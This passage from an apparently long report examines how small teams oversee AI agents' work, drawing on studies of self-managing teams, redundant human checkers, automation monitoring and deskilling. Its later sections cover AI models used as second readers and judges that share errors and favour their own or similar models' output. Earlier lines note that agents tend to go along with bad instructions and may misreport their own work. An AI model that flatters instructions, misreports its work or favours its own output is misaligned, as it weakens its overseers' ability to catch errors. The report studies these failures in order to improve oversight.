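Other field studies have conflicting results. Morgeson and colleagues describe Wall and colleagues' results as mixed, and list several studies with positive results and one with negative results. They suggest that many organisations may have adopted teams because they were fashionable, even for work that didn't need them. That would fit the mining case, where one man's carelessness quickly caused problems for another. People who work on unrelated tasks have fewer chances to catch one another's errors, even if their group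 has a lot of autonomy.

### Peers who watch too much or too little

Members of a self-managing team may still supervise each other. *Tightening the Iron Cage* (Barker, 1993) describes a small American electronics manufacturer that had replaced its supervisors with self-managing teams. Each team first agreed on values, such as delivering orders on time, which became expectations about behavior and eventually strict rules. One team decided that a member who kept arriving late would be out after the third time. Workers felt more closely watched than before because their teammates were always there, while a supervisor had sometimes been elsewhere.

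Barker's workers saw one another and felt free to object, which should help a team catch errors but may be hard on its members. However, the rules he describes mostly concerned attendance and effort, which are easy to see. A team may be strict about lateness and still overlook a wrong calculation. Members who fear their colleagues' judgement may also hide mistakes they would otherwise have mentioned.

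In *Too Much of a Good Thing?* (2004), Langfred studied 71 self-managing teams of MBA students and found that members who trusted one another more monitored one another less. The effect on performance depended on individual autonomy, meaning each member's freedom to decide how to do their own part. Teams with high trust and high autonomy performed worse. Members with less autonomy presumably had to coordinate anyway, so they would come across one another's mistakes without checking for them.

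The students had less at stake than founders do, and founders who have worked together for years may have better reasons for their trust. In *Optimal trust and teamwork*, Erdem (2003) used data from 142 members of 28 teams to argue, similarly, that a team can have too much trust and also needs critical enquiry. Neither study shows that founders should trust one another less. Langfred's result suggests the less unpleasant remedy of arranging the work so that people see one another's output even when they don't suspect a problem.

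### Whether agents weaken informal checking

The research on teams supports an argument by analogy about agents:

1. Colleagues catch one another's errors because they see each other's work, understand it and feel free to object.
2. An agent in a colleague's place provides less of at least one of these.
3. Nothing else in the team makes up the difference.

Informal checking therefore declines as agents take the place of colleagues.

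The mining study supports the first premise but shows that it is incomplete. Men in the separate groups saw and understood the faults they inherited, and nothing suggests that anyone forbade them to complain, but they had no reason to. People therefore also need a motive, which equal pay provided in the shared group.

The second premise is less certain. The strongest objection to it is that agents log everything they do and will answer questions at any time. A founder who suspects a particular mistake can often investigate an agent's work more thoroughly than a colleague's, because the agent can supply a complete transcript of its work and the founder doesn't have to worry about causing offense by asking for it.

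But the founder has to suspect something first. Informal checking works because people notice errors while doing something else. For example, a second developer at the booking company might need the new function the next morning and find that nothing calls it. The agent's log contains the same fact, but nobody has a reason to look for it there. Asking the agent is also less reliable, because its account of its own work can be wrong.

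A good agent may know more about the code than two of the three founders, but it lacks knowledge that nobody wrote down, such as a restaurant owner's remark on the phone that large parties always book late. This gap is probably a bigger problem than any lack of understanding. A team can also have one agent review another's work, though this helps less if both make the same mistakes.

The largest loss may be in objections to the founders. An employee has a stake in the company's survival and may tell a founder over lunch that an instruction is foolish. An agent can object too, but less reliably, because it tends to go along with instructions. When a founder consults an agent instead of a colleague, the colleague also has fewer chances to hear about a bad plan.

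Whether the third premise holds depends on what else the team does. Automated tests could catch some of the errors that colleagues used to notice. And a company that uses an agent instead of hiring its first support employee loses no informal checking, because that employee was never there. Its founders notice as much as before, but across more work. This is probably the more common case, since most of the companies Anthropic interviewed were hiring less rather than dismissing people. None of the research on self-managing teams involved AI agents, so nobody has measured the predicted decline in informal checking.

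### What a machine needs to be a team player

The analogy would be weaker if agents behaved more like colleagues. Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, list four things that people need in order to work jointly:

- **A Basic Compact:** an agreement, often unspoken, to work towards shared goals and to warn the others before dropping out.
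- **Mutual predictability:** each member can anticipate roughly what the others will do.
- **Mutual directability:** members can change what the others are doing as conditions change.
- **Common ground:** they share enough knowledge and assumptions to understand one another's messages.

Common ground takes continual effort. Klein and colleagues describe an army exercise in which an important event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander could not tell whether one staff officer had noticed it, so he called the officer to make sure. He knew that people with access to information may not have seen it, and the same is true of team members with access to an agent's log.

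The ten challenges apply these requirements to machines. An agent should make its status and intentions obvious, interpret signals from people, negotiate goals and help direct attention to what matters. Klein and colleagues illustrate the last of these with ice on an aircraft's wing. The automation can invisibly compensate for the uneven lift, so the crew may learn of the trouble only when the automation is close to its limit and they have to take over. A human co-pilot would probably have mentioned having to pull harder and harder on the controls. A coding agent creates a similar risk if it keeps working around a failing payment service without telling anyone that the service is getting worse.

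The usual remedy is an alarm that sounds when some measure crosses a threshold. Klein and colleagues warn that an alarm with a fixed threshold tends to go off too often or too late. A good colleague adjusts to the situation, and may wait to raise a small problem if the other person is dealing with an outage.

Klein and colleagues wrote that no automation of the time, or on the horizon, could fully enter a Basic Compact. AI agents have since come much closer. They can discuss a plan in ordinary language and accept a correction halfway through, which covers part of directability and goal negotiation. *How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) names directability and observability as the two basic requirements. Observability means that people can see what the machine is doing and what it will do next. Agents do worse on observability because they produce far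 more text than anyone can read.

Agents are also poor at managing people's attention. Hochstein connects the complaint that agents make every request sound urgent with two of the ten challenges, modelling what other participants are doing and reading their signals. An agent that doesn't know its supervisor is handling an outage cannot judge whether its question should wait. Klein and colleagues point out that a more adaptable machine can be harder to anticipate, so agents may become less predictable as they improve.

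### Shared and separate fleets

Two companies of the same size can differ greatly in how much their members check one another. Suppose each has three founders, with the same workload and ten weekly hours of careful checking as in the first example. Planned checks then leave about 15 of 20 errors in both.

In the first company, the founders share one stream of agent work. Any of them can take the next task, and each regularly builds on what another founder's agent has made. In the second company, each founder runs a separate fleet, with one running the coding agents, another the support agents and the third the reservation agents, much as at the booking company.

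Let *r* be the chance that a founder comes across a colleague's flawed piece of work before it takes effect, and *q* the chance of then noticing the error. If the two colleagues notice errors independently of each other and of the planned checks, the chance that at least one of them catches it is

1 − (1 − *rq*)².

In the table, *q* is 20% in both companies, and only *r* differs.

| | Shared stream | Separate fleets |
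|---|---|---|
| Errors left after planned checks | 15.2 | 15.2 |
| Chance that a given colleague comes across the flawed work (*r*) | 50% | 5% |
| Chance that at least one colleague notices the error | 19% | 2% |
| Errors that escape | 12.3 | 14.9 |

The assumption that *q* is equal probably favours the separate fleets. A founder who never works with the reservation agent is less likely to recognise a mistake in its chats. The founders also have less reason to look, because one fleet's errors rarely make work for the person who runs another. They share the company's profits, as the miners in the shared group shared their pay, but otherwise they resemble the 14 separate groups. They combine high trust with high individual autonomy, the conditions under which Langfred's teams did worse.

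Sharing also has drawbacks. Klein and colleagues stress that coordination continually takes time and energy. If each founder in the first company spends two of the ten checking hours on coordination, escaped errors rise from 12.3 to 13.1, still below 14.9. But if *q* is only 5% in both companies, the first company has 15.4 escaped errors with the same two hours of coordination and the second has 15.1, so sharing would do slightly more harm than good. Founders who share a stream may also each assume that someone else has checked it.

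Separating agents' tasks also makes the agents less likely to break one another's code, which is why most of the developers Long and colleagues interviewed did this. A team can still rotate its people while keeping the agents' tasks separate. For example, the founder who usually runs the coding agents could take over support for a week and read customers' complaints about the code those agents wrote. The founder would be slower at first, and some teams may decide not to rotate for that reason.

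A team can also end up with separate fleets without choosing to. Langfred (2007) proposes in *The downside of self-management* that self-managing teams may unintentionally restructure themselves in inefficient ways in response to conflict. If two founders keep arguing over the same code, each may take half of it and stop touching the other's. They would argue less, but they would no longer come across each other's mistakes.

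## When a second reader helps

Founders who no longer come across each other's mistakes can still agree to read each other's work. A second reader is a person or machine that checks work that somebody has already checked. This is a form of redundancy, which means giving several people or parts the same job so that it still gets done if one of them fails. Hospitals use it when two radiologists read the same mammogram, or when two nurses each work out the same drug dose.

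A second reader helps most when the two readers are independent, meaning that the second is just as likely to catch an error the first missed as any other error. People are seldom independent in this way, because some errors are hard for everyone to see and people may check differently when they know somebody else is checking too.

### The arithmetic of a second reading

Suppose that two readers each catch 70% of errors. If they are independent, the second catches 70% of the 30% that the first missed, and only 9% escape. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, does the same calculation and adds a third independent reader, who would bring the misses down to 2.7%. But the errors that the first reader missed are probably harder than average. If the second reader catches only 30% of them, 21% escape. In general, the share that escapes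 is

(1 − *d*)(1 − *g*),

where *d* is the first reader's detection rate and *g* is the share of the first reader's misses that the second one catches. A second reader's detection rate when working alone can be a poor guide to *g*.

Readers may also try less hard. Social loafing means putting in less effort when others share the same task. People clap more quietly in a group than alone, and Skitka cites an experiment in which groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone when they watched for brief flashes on a screen. Two independent readers do better than one diligent reader only if each still catches more than

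1 − √(1 − *d*)

of the errors. If the diligent reader catches 70%, this threshold is about 45%, so both members of a pair can lose a third of their effectiveness and still come out slightly ahead. If the diligent reader catches 99%, the threshold is 90%, and a much smaller loss cancels the benefit. A pair therefore has most room for loafing on work that one person checks badly.

A second reading also uses time that a team could spend on work nobody has read. In the earlier example, the three founders can make 120 checks a week, each catching 80% of errors, on 400 pieces of work that contain 20 errors. If they read 120 different pieces, they catch 4.8 errors on average. If they read 60 pieces twice, they catch only 2.9, even if the two readers miss errors independently. At that detection rate, reading one piece a second time is more useful than reading another for the first time only if an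 error in the first piece was five times as likely or would do five times as much harm. Changes to the code that handles payments may justify a second reading, but most replies to customers won't.

### Two people watching one machine

Skitka's flight simulation, described earlier, also had a version with crews. Of its 144 students, 48 flew alone and 96 in pairs. The automated aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. In each pair, one student acted as pilot and made all the responses. The other helped monitor the instruments while doing two-digit multiplications, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

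Across all conditions, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Pairs did not do significantly better than individuals on either measure. If each member of a pair had independently missed 31% of the events, and the pilot had acted on everything the co-pilot noticed, pairs would have missed about 0.6 of the six.

Training helped slightly more than adding a second person did. Students warned about both kinds of error followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. But they missed just as many unannounced events, a result that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also report in the journal version. Displaying the word "Verify" beside every instruction had no significant effect.

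The experiment did not record where each student was looking, so it cannot show why the second person added so little. The co-pilots may have loafed, or the multiplication may have kept them busy. Domeinski and colleagues (2007) got closer to an answer by simulating the control room of a chemical plant, where people had to click to see the data behind the automation's decisions, so their clicks showed how much they checked. People who believed a partner was monitoring the same process checked it less than people working alone, and ran a higher risk of missing failures.

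*Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, 2013) found the same with 46 participants in three groups. Participants with a partner checked less than participants alone and more often missed an unexpected failure. The effect was smaller in a third group, who also had partners but expected individual feedback on their monitoring afterwards.

Unlike these two studies, *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) compared what a pair did together with what one person did alone. Its 36 participants monitored 144 automated decisions while handling two other tasks. On average, people working alone fully checked 112 of the decisions, and people with a partner each checked 85. The two members of a pair together checked 125, which was not significantly more than one person alone. Pairs had a visible advantage at first, but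 it nearly disappeared as lone participants began to check more and partners began to check less. The automation never failed during the experiment, so the study measured how much people checked but not how well they detected failures.

In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018), people who shared the monitoring with a partner and expected feedback only on the team's result found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone. Together, the two partners found no more failures than one person working alone did. Partners who expected individual feedback checked about as much as people working alone, and together they found more failures than one person did.

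Loafing may not explain all of that loss. If partners had missed failures independently of each other, a 25% drop in each one's detection rate would have cancelled the benefit of a second person only if someone working alone caught at least 89% of failures. If a lone person caught 70%, each partner would have caught 52.5%, and the pair together 77%. So lone participants may have been very good at the task, partners may have missed the same failures, or the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest improvement.

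### Reading one after another

Most reviews are sequential, with one person finishing before the next begins, unlike monitoring the same machine at the same time. Cymek (2024) tested sequential reviews with simulated mammograms. Participants looked for a letter E, which appeared in a tenth of the 320 images, and had to ignore the similar letter F. The images were blurred except where participants moved the mouse, so Cymek could track how much of each image they inspected. A coloured frame put them under mild time pressure.

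In one experiment with 60 participants, second readers could not see the first reader's marks. In another with 57, they saw marks that supposedly came from the first reader. These marks were correct for the first three-quarters of the session and then stopped, as if a reliable colleague had become tired. In both experiments the partners were not really connected, and Cymek combined their results afterwards.

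The table compares these experiments with the one on 144 automated decisions. The last column shows what two independent people would achieve if each worked as well as someone working alone.

| Task | One person alone | Each person with a partner | Pair together | Two independent people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical plant: decisions checked | 78% | 59% | 87% | 95% |
| Images, marks hidden: targets found | 40% | 50% and 46% | 71% | 64% |
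| Images, marks visible: targets found | 36% | 44% and 34% | 67% | 59% |

The image readers who worked in pairs did slightly better than expected from two people working independently, because the partners tended to try at least as hard as people working alone. The individual differences in targets found could be due to chance, but the pairs' advantage over one person was clear in both experiments. Pairs also raised more false alarms. Per 320 images, they raised 3.0 in the first experiment and 4.3 in the second, compared with 1.6 in both for one person.

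Second readers who could see the first reader's marks spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first readers. They also raised fewer false alarms, an average of 0.4 compared with 3.8, so they may have treated the task as a quick check of the first reader's work. Even so, pairs found about the same share of targets whether or not the second reader could see the marks.

The main difference between the tasks may be that the image readers had nothing else to do. In an earlier experiment by Cymek and Manzey, participants checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks. Those who saw the results of a highly reliable first checker cut back their own checks substantially, while those who could not see them did not. A founder who reviews a colleague's code while customers wait for replies is in much the same position.

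The reliability of the first reader matters too. Conte and Jacobs, in *Redundant systems influences on performance* (1997), argued that people in a redundant system adjust their effort to how reliable the other parts seem. According to Cymek's review, participants in their experiment who checked a document after a highly reliable reader spent less time on it and missed more errors, but those who followed a less reliable reader did not. What people see of a colleague's work seems to matter more than the colleague's reputation. In another study that Cymek describes, inspectors who were told they were following a very experienced colleague found as many flaws as those who were told nothing, probably because both groups could see that the colleague had missed a third of the flaws.

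The evidence from hospitals is mixed. Some studies of mammography found that two radiologists caught slightly more cancers than one, while others found no difference or found that false alarms outweighed the gain. Nurses and other staff told interviewers that double-checking drug doses can weaken individual responsibility. People may also skip the second check when they are short of time, or defer to a senior colleague. The same deference could easily occur in a company where one founder knows the code much better than the others.

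### A person reading after a machine

People who review agents' work usually start after a machine has done its part. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked 42 students to look for scratches, cracked capacitors and soldering faults in pictures of circuit boards. Half worked alone. The others saw marks from a robot arm that had supposedly inspected the boards first. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects and missed five near the end.

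Students working alone found an average of 4.23 of those five defects, while students checking after the robot found 3.30. Both groups spent about the same time searching and uncovered about the same area of each board. The students who followed the robot apparently looked at some defects without registering them. A team that measures its reviews by time spent or files opened would miss this difference.

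The students were still useful as second readers. The robot missed 5.2% of the defects, and a student's check reduced that by about two-thirds, to about 1.8%. If the students had been as attentive as those working alone, 0.8% would have remained, less than half as much. The experiment tested only five missed defects, so these figures are rough.

### Sagan's case against more checks

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), a paper about guards at nuclear sites, that adding checks can make a system less safe. One reason is that a single cause can defeat all the backups. In July 1989, the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded, and the debris disabled all three hydraulic systems. Sagan also argued that people shirk when others share the responsibility and take greater risks when they believe a backup will protect them. A founder might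 merge a half-finished change because somebody else will review it.

Cymek and colleagues describe a calculation in which Sagan assumed that each added person reduces every individual's reliability by about 15%. The figures below apply that idea to someone who catches 90% of errors alone and whose catch rate falls by 15 percentage points with each person added.

| People checking | Each catches | All of them miss |
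|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 75% | 6.3% |
| 3 | 60% | 6.4% |
| 4 | 45% | 9.2% |
| 5 | 30% | 16.8% |

A second person helps, a third adds nothing, and five people miss more than one would alone. This result assumes that effort keeps falling by the same amount with each added person. The experiments on shared monitoring and double reading did not test that assumption because they never gave a task to more than two people. Pairs in those experiments sometimes did no better than one person, but they did not do significantly worse. This is stronger evidence that a second checker can be a waste of time than that adding one is dangerous.

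People also loafed less, or not at all, when they expected individual feedback, so teams have some control over loafing. For example, the founders could record who read each change and tell that person when an error in it surfaces later. They would take longer than the researchers in Berlin to discover who had read carelessly, because some errors surface only after months.

Common causes are harder to deal with, but they call for a different kind of backup rather than none. The DC-10 had lost every hydraulic system, and a fourth hydraulic line along the same route might not have helped. The crew instead steered by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines, and a training pilot travelling as a passenger came forward to work the throttles. The aircraft crashed on landing, but 184 of the 296 people on board survived.

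### From five people on the flight deck to two

Aviation is the best-documented case of a safety-critical team that has kept shrinking. After the Second World War, a long-haul crew could include two pilots, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Better equipment replaced the three specialists one by one. The flight engineer was the last to be replaced, and pilots' unions opposed the change. In 1981, a US presidential task force concluded that two pilots could safely fly the new generation of jets without a flight engineer.

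Those reductions left two pilots who could do the same job. One flies while the other monitors the flight and speaks up about mistakes, and either can take over. In Trist's terms, the crew lost specialised parts but kept some redundancy of functions. Removing one of these two pilots would differ from the earlier reductions because nobody on the flight deck could then check or replace the remaining pilot.

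The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has studied that step because the industry wanted it and new technology might make it safe. According to the aviation magazine FLYER, the study covered flights with one pilot throughout and flights with one pilot at the controls part of the time. In the second kind, one pilot would fly alone for long stretches of the cruise while the other rested, probably outside the flight deck. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots and opposes both versions, says the aim is to get around the usual limits on flying hours by giving pilots longer rests in the air.

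A consortium led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre did the research, and EASA published the conclusions in June 2025. They were unfavourable even to the partial version. African Pilot quotes the finding that a level of safety equivalent to a normal crew's "can currently not be demonstrated". AIN's *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* (2025) reports that EASA would need more research and new technology before it could recommend going ahead.

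afm.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) lists the loss of cross-checking among the regulator's reasons, along with the risk of a pilot becoming incapacitated, tired or drowsy. EASA will reconsider reduced crews only after manufacturers have developed and tested a "smart cockpit", according to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*. Such a cockpit would manage the pilot's workload, monitor the pilot's health, detect security threats and provide an automatic backup.

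The conclusion means that nobody has shown reduced crews to be as safe as two-pilot crews, but it doesn't establish how much more dangerous they would be. EASA's *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* also carries a disclaimer that it expresses the contractor's opinion, which EASA may not share. Still, the decision seems to conflict with Skitka's finding that a second crew member made no difference. One explanation is that Skitka's co-pilots were students busy with multiplication, who could speak up but not act. The experiment also didn't test what happens when a pilot falls ill or falls asleep, which is one of the main reasons for having two.

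A lone founder, like a lone pilot, has no backup. If the founder gets the flu, the agents can keep answering customers for three days while nobody reads what they write. An airline has to satisfy a regulator before it removes a pilot, but a software company can usually drop its second reviewer without showing anyone that one is enough.

### When the second reader is another AI

A team that can't spare a person can have an AI model read its agents' work. The model does not get tired or have other customers waiting. It may overlook details in a long document, but it can read everything, which is a big advantage for a team that reads less than a third of what its agents produce.

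Suppose the booking company's founders add a mediocre machine reader. It catches half of the errors in the week's 400 pieces of work and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. That makes 48 flagged pieces, of which 10 contain errors. The founders check all 48 and use their remaining 72 checks on a random selection of the other 352. If they still catch 80% of the errors in whatever they check, about 10.4 errors escape each week, compared with 15.2 without the machine. Even if they catch only 40% of the errors in the unflagged pieces they check, because errors the machine misses are also harder for people to spot, about 11.2 escape.

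A second machine reader is likely to help less, because AI models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Picking at random from three wrong answers would have produced a match a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture made more similar errors, but so did larger and more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

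The 60% figure is the share of identical wrong answers among questions that both models got wrong, not the share of the first model's errors that the second would miss. Suppose the second model also gets wrong half of the questions that the first got wrong. The two would then give the same wrong answer on 30% of the first model's errors. A team comparing their answers would see a disagreement on the other 70%, including some questions that both models got wrong. This works only if the second model answers without seeing the first one's answer. A model that judges the first one's answer instead may accept more mistakes.

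A model used as a judge also tends to give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble its own. Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025) found this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, where they measured how far models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy would predict. They also found that mistakes were becoming more similar as models became more capable.

If that trend has continued in models released since, second readers are becoming less useful even as the work improves. Suppose a coding agent's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, while the share of its errors that a second model catches falls from 70% to 30%. Undetected errors fall from 3% of tasks to 1.4%, but the second model goes from preventing seven errors per hundred tasks to preventing 0.6. The improvement came from the agent, though a team could easily credit the second model.

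Models may also prefer their own work for reasons other than shared mistakes. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI found that models given tasks from its own research preferred their output to better work by people. A founder who asks the support agent to choose between its own draft and a colleague's may therefore get a biased answer. Removing the names might reduce the bias, though a model may still favour text that reads like its own.

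### Choosing a second reader

A founder and a model catch more mistakes together than two copies of the model if they miss different things. The model can search fifteen files for a function that nothing calls, which few people would do by hand. The founder may know that a restaurant closes on Mondays, which isn't in any of those files. A second model from another developer is probably better than a second copy of the first, but Kim and colleagues' results suggest that switching developers helps less than one might hope.

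Giving the same reader different evidence can also help. A reviewing model that sees only the coding agent's summary will probably repeat any false claim in it. It is more likely to find the error if it gets the restaurant's original request and a working copy of the product instead of the summary. A founder who calls ten customers about their closed tickets can find problems that the tickets don't show. If a requirement is clear enough, the team can write a test for it and skip the second reading.

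Less evidence supports hiding the first verdict from the second reader. In Cymek's image experiments, hiding it made no clear difference to the number of targets that pairs found, although it did prevent loafing when people had other tasks. Cymek also cites a Dutch mammography study in which radiologists who could not see the first reading caught marginally more cancers but raised slightly more false alarms. The second reading also takes longer when the verdict is hidden, because the reader has to search everything instead of going straight to the flagged parts.

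The founders could compromise by reading a random sample before they see the machine's flags, and using the flags for everything else. The sample would also let them estimate how many errors both readers missed. Suppose that over a month a founder finds 18 errors in the sample, the machine finds 12, and 9 of these are the same. The founder caught 9 of the machine's 12, which suggests a detection rate of 75%. The machine caught 9 of the founder's 18, or 50%. If the two are independent, the sample contained about

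18 × 12 / 9 = 24

errors. Between them they found 21, so about three are left. With such small numbers the estimate is imprecise, and it will be too low if the founder and the machine tend to miss the same errors.

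## Losing the skill that oversight needs

Any check, including a second reading, works only if the person doing it can recognise an error. People learn to do that mainly by doing the work themselves, so a team that hands the work to agents may gradually become worse at judging it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this argument about industrial plants in 1983. Researchers have since tested parts of it on doctors and programmers, with mixed results.

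### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder. Designers automate the routine work and leave the operator to take over when something goes wrong. But operators learn how a plant behaves by running it, and their knowledge and physical skills fade without use. The operator who takes over has therefore had little recent practice, yet needs more skill than usual because the plant is not running normally.

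An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and then overcorrects. An expert who has spent years watching an automated system may have become a beginner again, and may be unable to tell whether swings in the process come from a fault in the plant or from their own corrections. A founder who has to repair an agent's code by hand may have the same difficulty when each fix seems to break something else.

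The problem can take years to appear. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack those skills. A company that has just adopted agents may be in the same position, because its founders wrote the first version of the product themselves.

Delegating work to agents can lead to three kinds of loss, which take very different amounts of time to repair. Awareness of the current situation, such as what the agents have changed since yesterday, can return within minutes or hours. Bainbridge mentions that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Skill at the task, such as reading code, may take weeks or months of practice to rebuild. Knowledge of how a particular system is built, such as why the booking software stores cancelled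 reservations separately, may be lost permanently if the only person who had it has left.

A team can often pause the work long enough to regain awareness. Bainbridge recommends shutting a process down automatically where that is simple and cheap, which it isn't for an aircraft in flight. The founders of the booking company can pause the reservation agent and ask diners to phone while they work out what has happened. An hour's pause won't reverse either of the other two losses.

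### Doctors after working with AI

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI tool that marks suspicious spots on the screen, but used it only on certain days. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared 1,443 examinations done without the tool in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

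The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower (95% confidence interval: 11% to 47%).

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the season or a change in the mix of patients could therefore explain some of the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also advises against blaming AI alone for the fall. The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, so they may mostly have missed the less dangerous ones.

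Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, was surprised by the result and suspected that the doctors had come to rely too much on the tool (Rogelberg, 2025). If they had only got used to waiting for its marks, they had not forgotten what an adenoma looks like and might drop the habit fairly quickly.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without an AI tool, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of examinations in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

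| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after the tool was removed than before it was introduced. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall of up to 24% in the odds of finding a polyp, so they may have lost a little skill, but probably not as much as the Polish result suggests. They also found no more polyps with the tool than without it, so perhaps they never relied on it. The inexperienced doctors benefited from the tool, but two of the seven performed fewer than 20 examinations in the last phase. Beginners would also normally improve over two years, so an unchanged rate could hide some loss of skill. An editorial on a separate study by Okumura and colleagues, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*,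 calls that study's findings "a reassuring signal".

A real loss of unaided skill can be worth accepting. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If the rate without AI falls by 6.0 points, doctors still find adenomas in more patients overall as long as they use AI in more than 6.0/(6.0 + 8.1), or 43%, of examinations. This reasoning does not apply to the booking company, whose founders need their skill to catch errors while the agents are working, as well as to do the work themselves when the agents are switched off.

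### Learning with an AI's help

AI may keep people from acquiring a skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half could consult an AI chat assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Programmers who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The assistant did not make programmers significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes interacting with it.

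The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the part of the quiz closest to catching an agent's mistakes. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to resolve them alone. Scores also seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Four who had it write everything averaged 39%, while seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65% and took just two and a half minutes longer. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the stronger programmers may have asked better questions.

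*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews other trials, which had mixed results. In one, with about 1,000 school students, an ordinary chatbot raised scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered scores by 17% on a later exam taken without it. Students whose chatbot gave hints instead of solutions showed no detectable loss. A trial with 117 participants found no difference in what people learned, and one with 211 found that access to AI raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations.

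Fan concludes that the result seems to depend on who does the thinking, though no trial has established this. Fan also concludes that none of the evidence supports a claim about whole populations. Two further studies fit the pattern. In *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), Yao followed 10,419 competitive programmers and found signs that AI held back those who used it instead of practicing, but not those who used it alongside practice. In the logic-puzzle experiment *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people also developed less skill when AI help replaced their own reasoning. A founder who gives an agent a goal and waits for the result is closer to the students who received solutions than to those who received hints.

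### Knowing one's own code

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) measured how well people could find errors in code they had just produced. Thirty-five students, academics and developers each wrote one short piece of Java alone and another with an AI chat assistant. The researchers then planted errors in both pieces, and in a third that the participant had never seen, and asked the participant to find them.

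| | Written alone | Written with AI | Never seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent writing | 24 min 41 s | 14 min 31 s | – |
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Estimated time per error found | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |

The assistant saved about ten minutes of writing and added only half a minute of searching, but participants missed 20% of the errors instead of 11.5%. They could have spent some of the saved time checking, but screen recordings showed no obvious increase in checks on the AI-assisted code, and ten participants admitted they had checked it only superficially.

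The gap may be wider with current agents. The researchers used a fairly weak model that failed one of the three tasks on the first attempt every time they tried it, so some participants had to work through its mistakes. Five said that making errors while programming later helped them find the planted ones. But participants searched the code soon after writing it and often found errors because they remembered the original. Months later, they might remember little of either version.

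An experiment with a coding agent found a larger difference. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a small browser game. Some used an agent that edited their files, while others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. The agent users built more accurate games but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on 12 questions about their own code. When the students then had to add features without the agent, the two groups did about equally well, although the agent users had started from better code.

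Students who accepted the agent's changes file by file averaged 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for those who let changes through automatically. But the file-by-file reviewers had also scored higher on an initial skills test, and they still fell short of the chatbot group's average. Weak and strong students who used an agent submitted equally accurate games, so a founder who looks only at finished work may not be able to tell which colleague could find a fault in it.

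However, Oertel and colleagues cite a smaller study of 21 participants in which AI made no major difference to understanding.

### What Anthropic's engineers noticed

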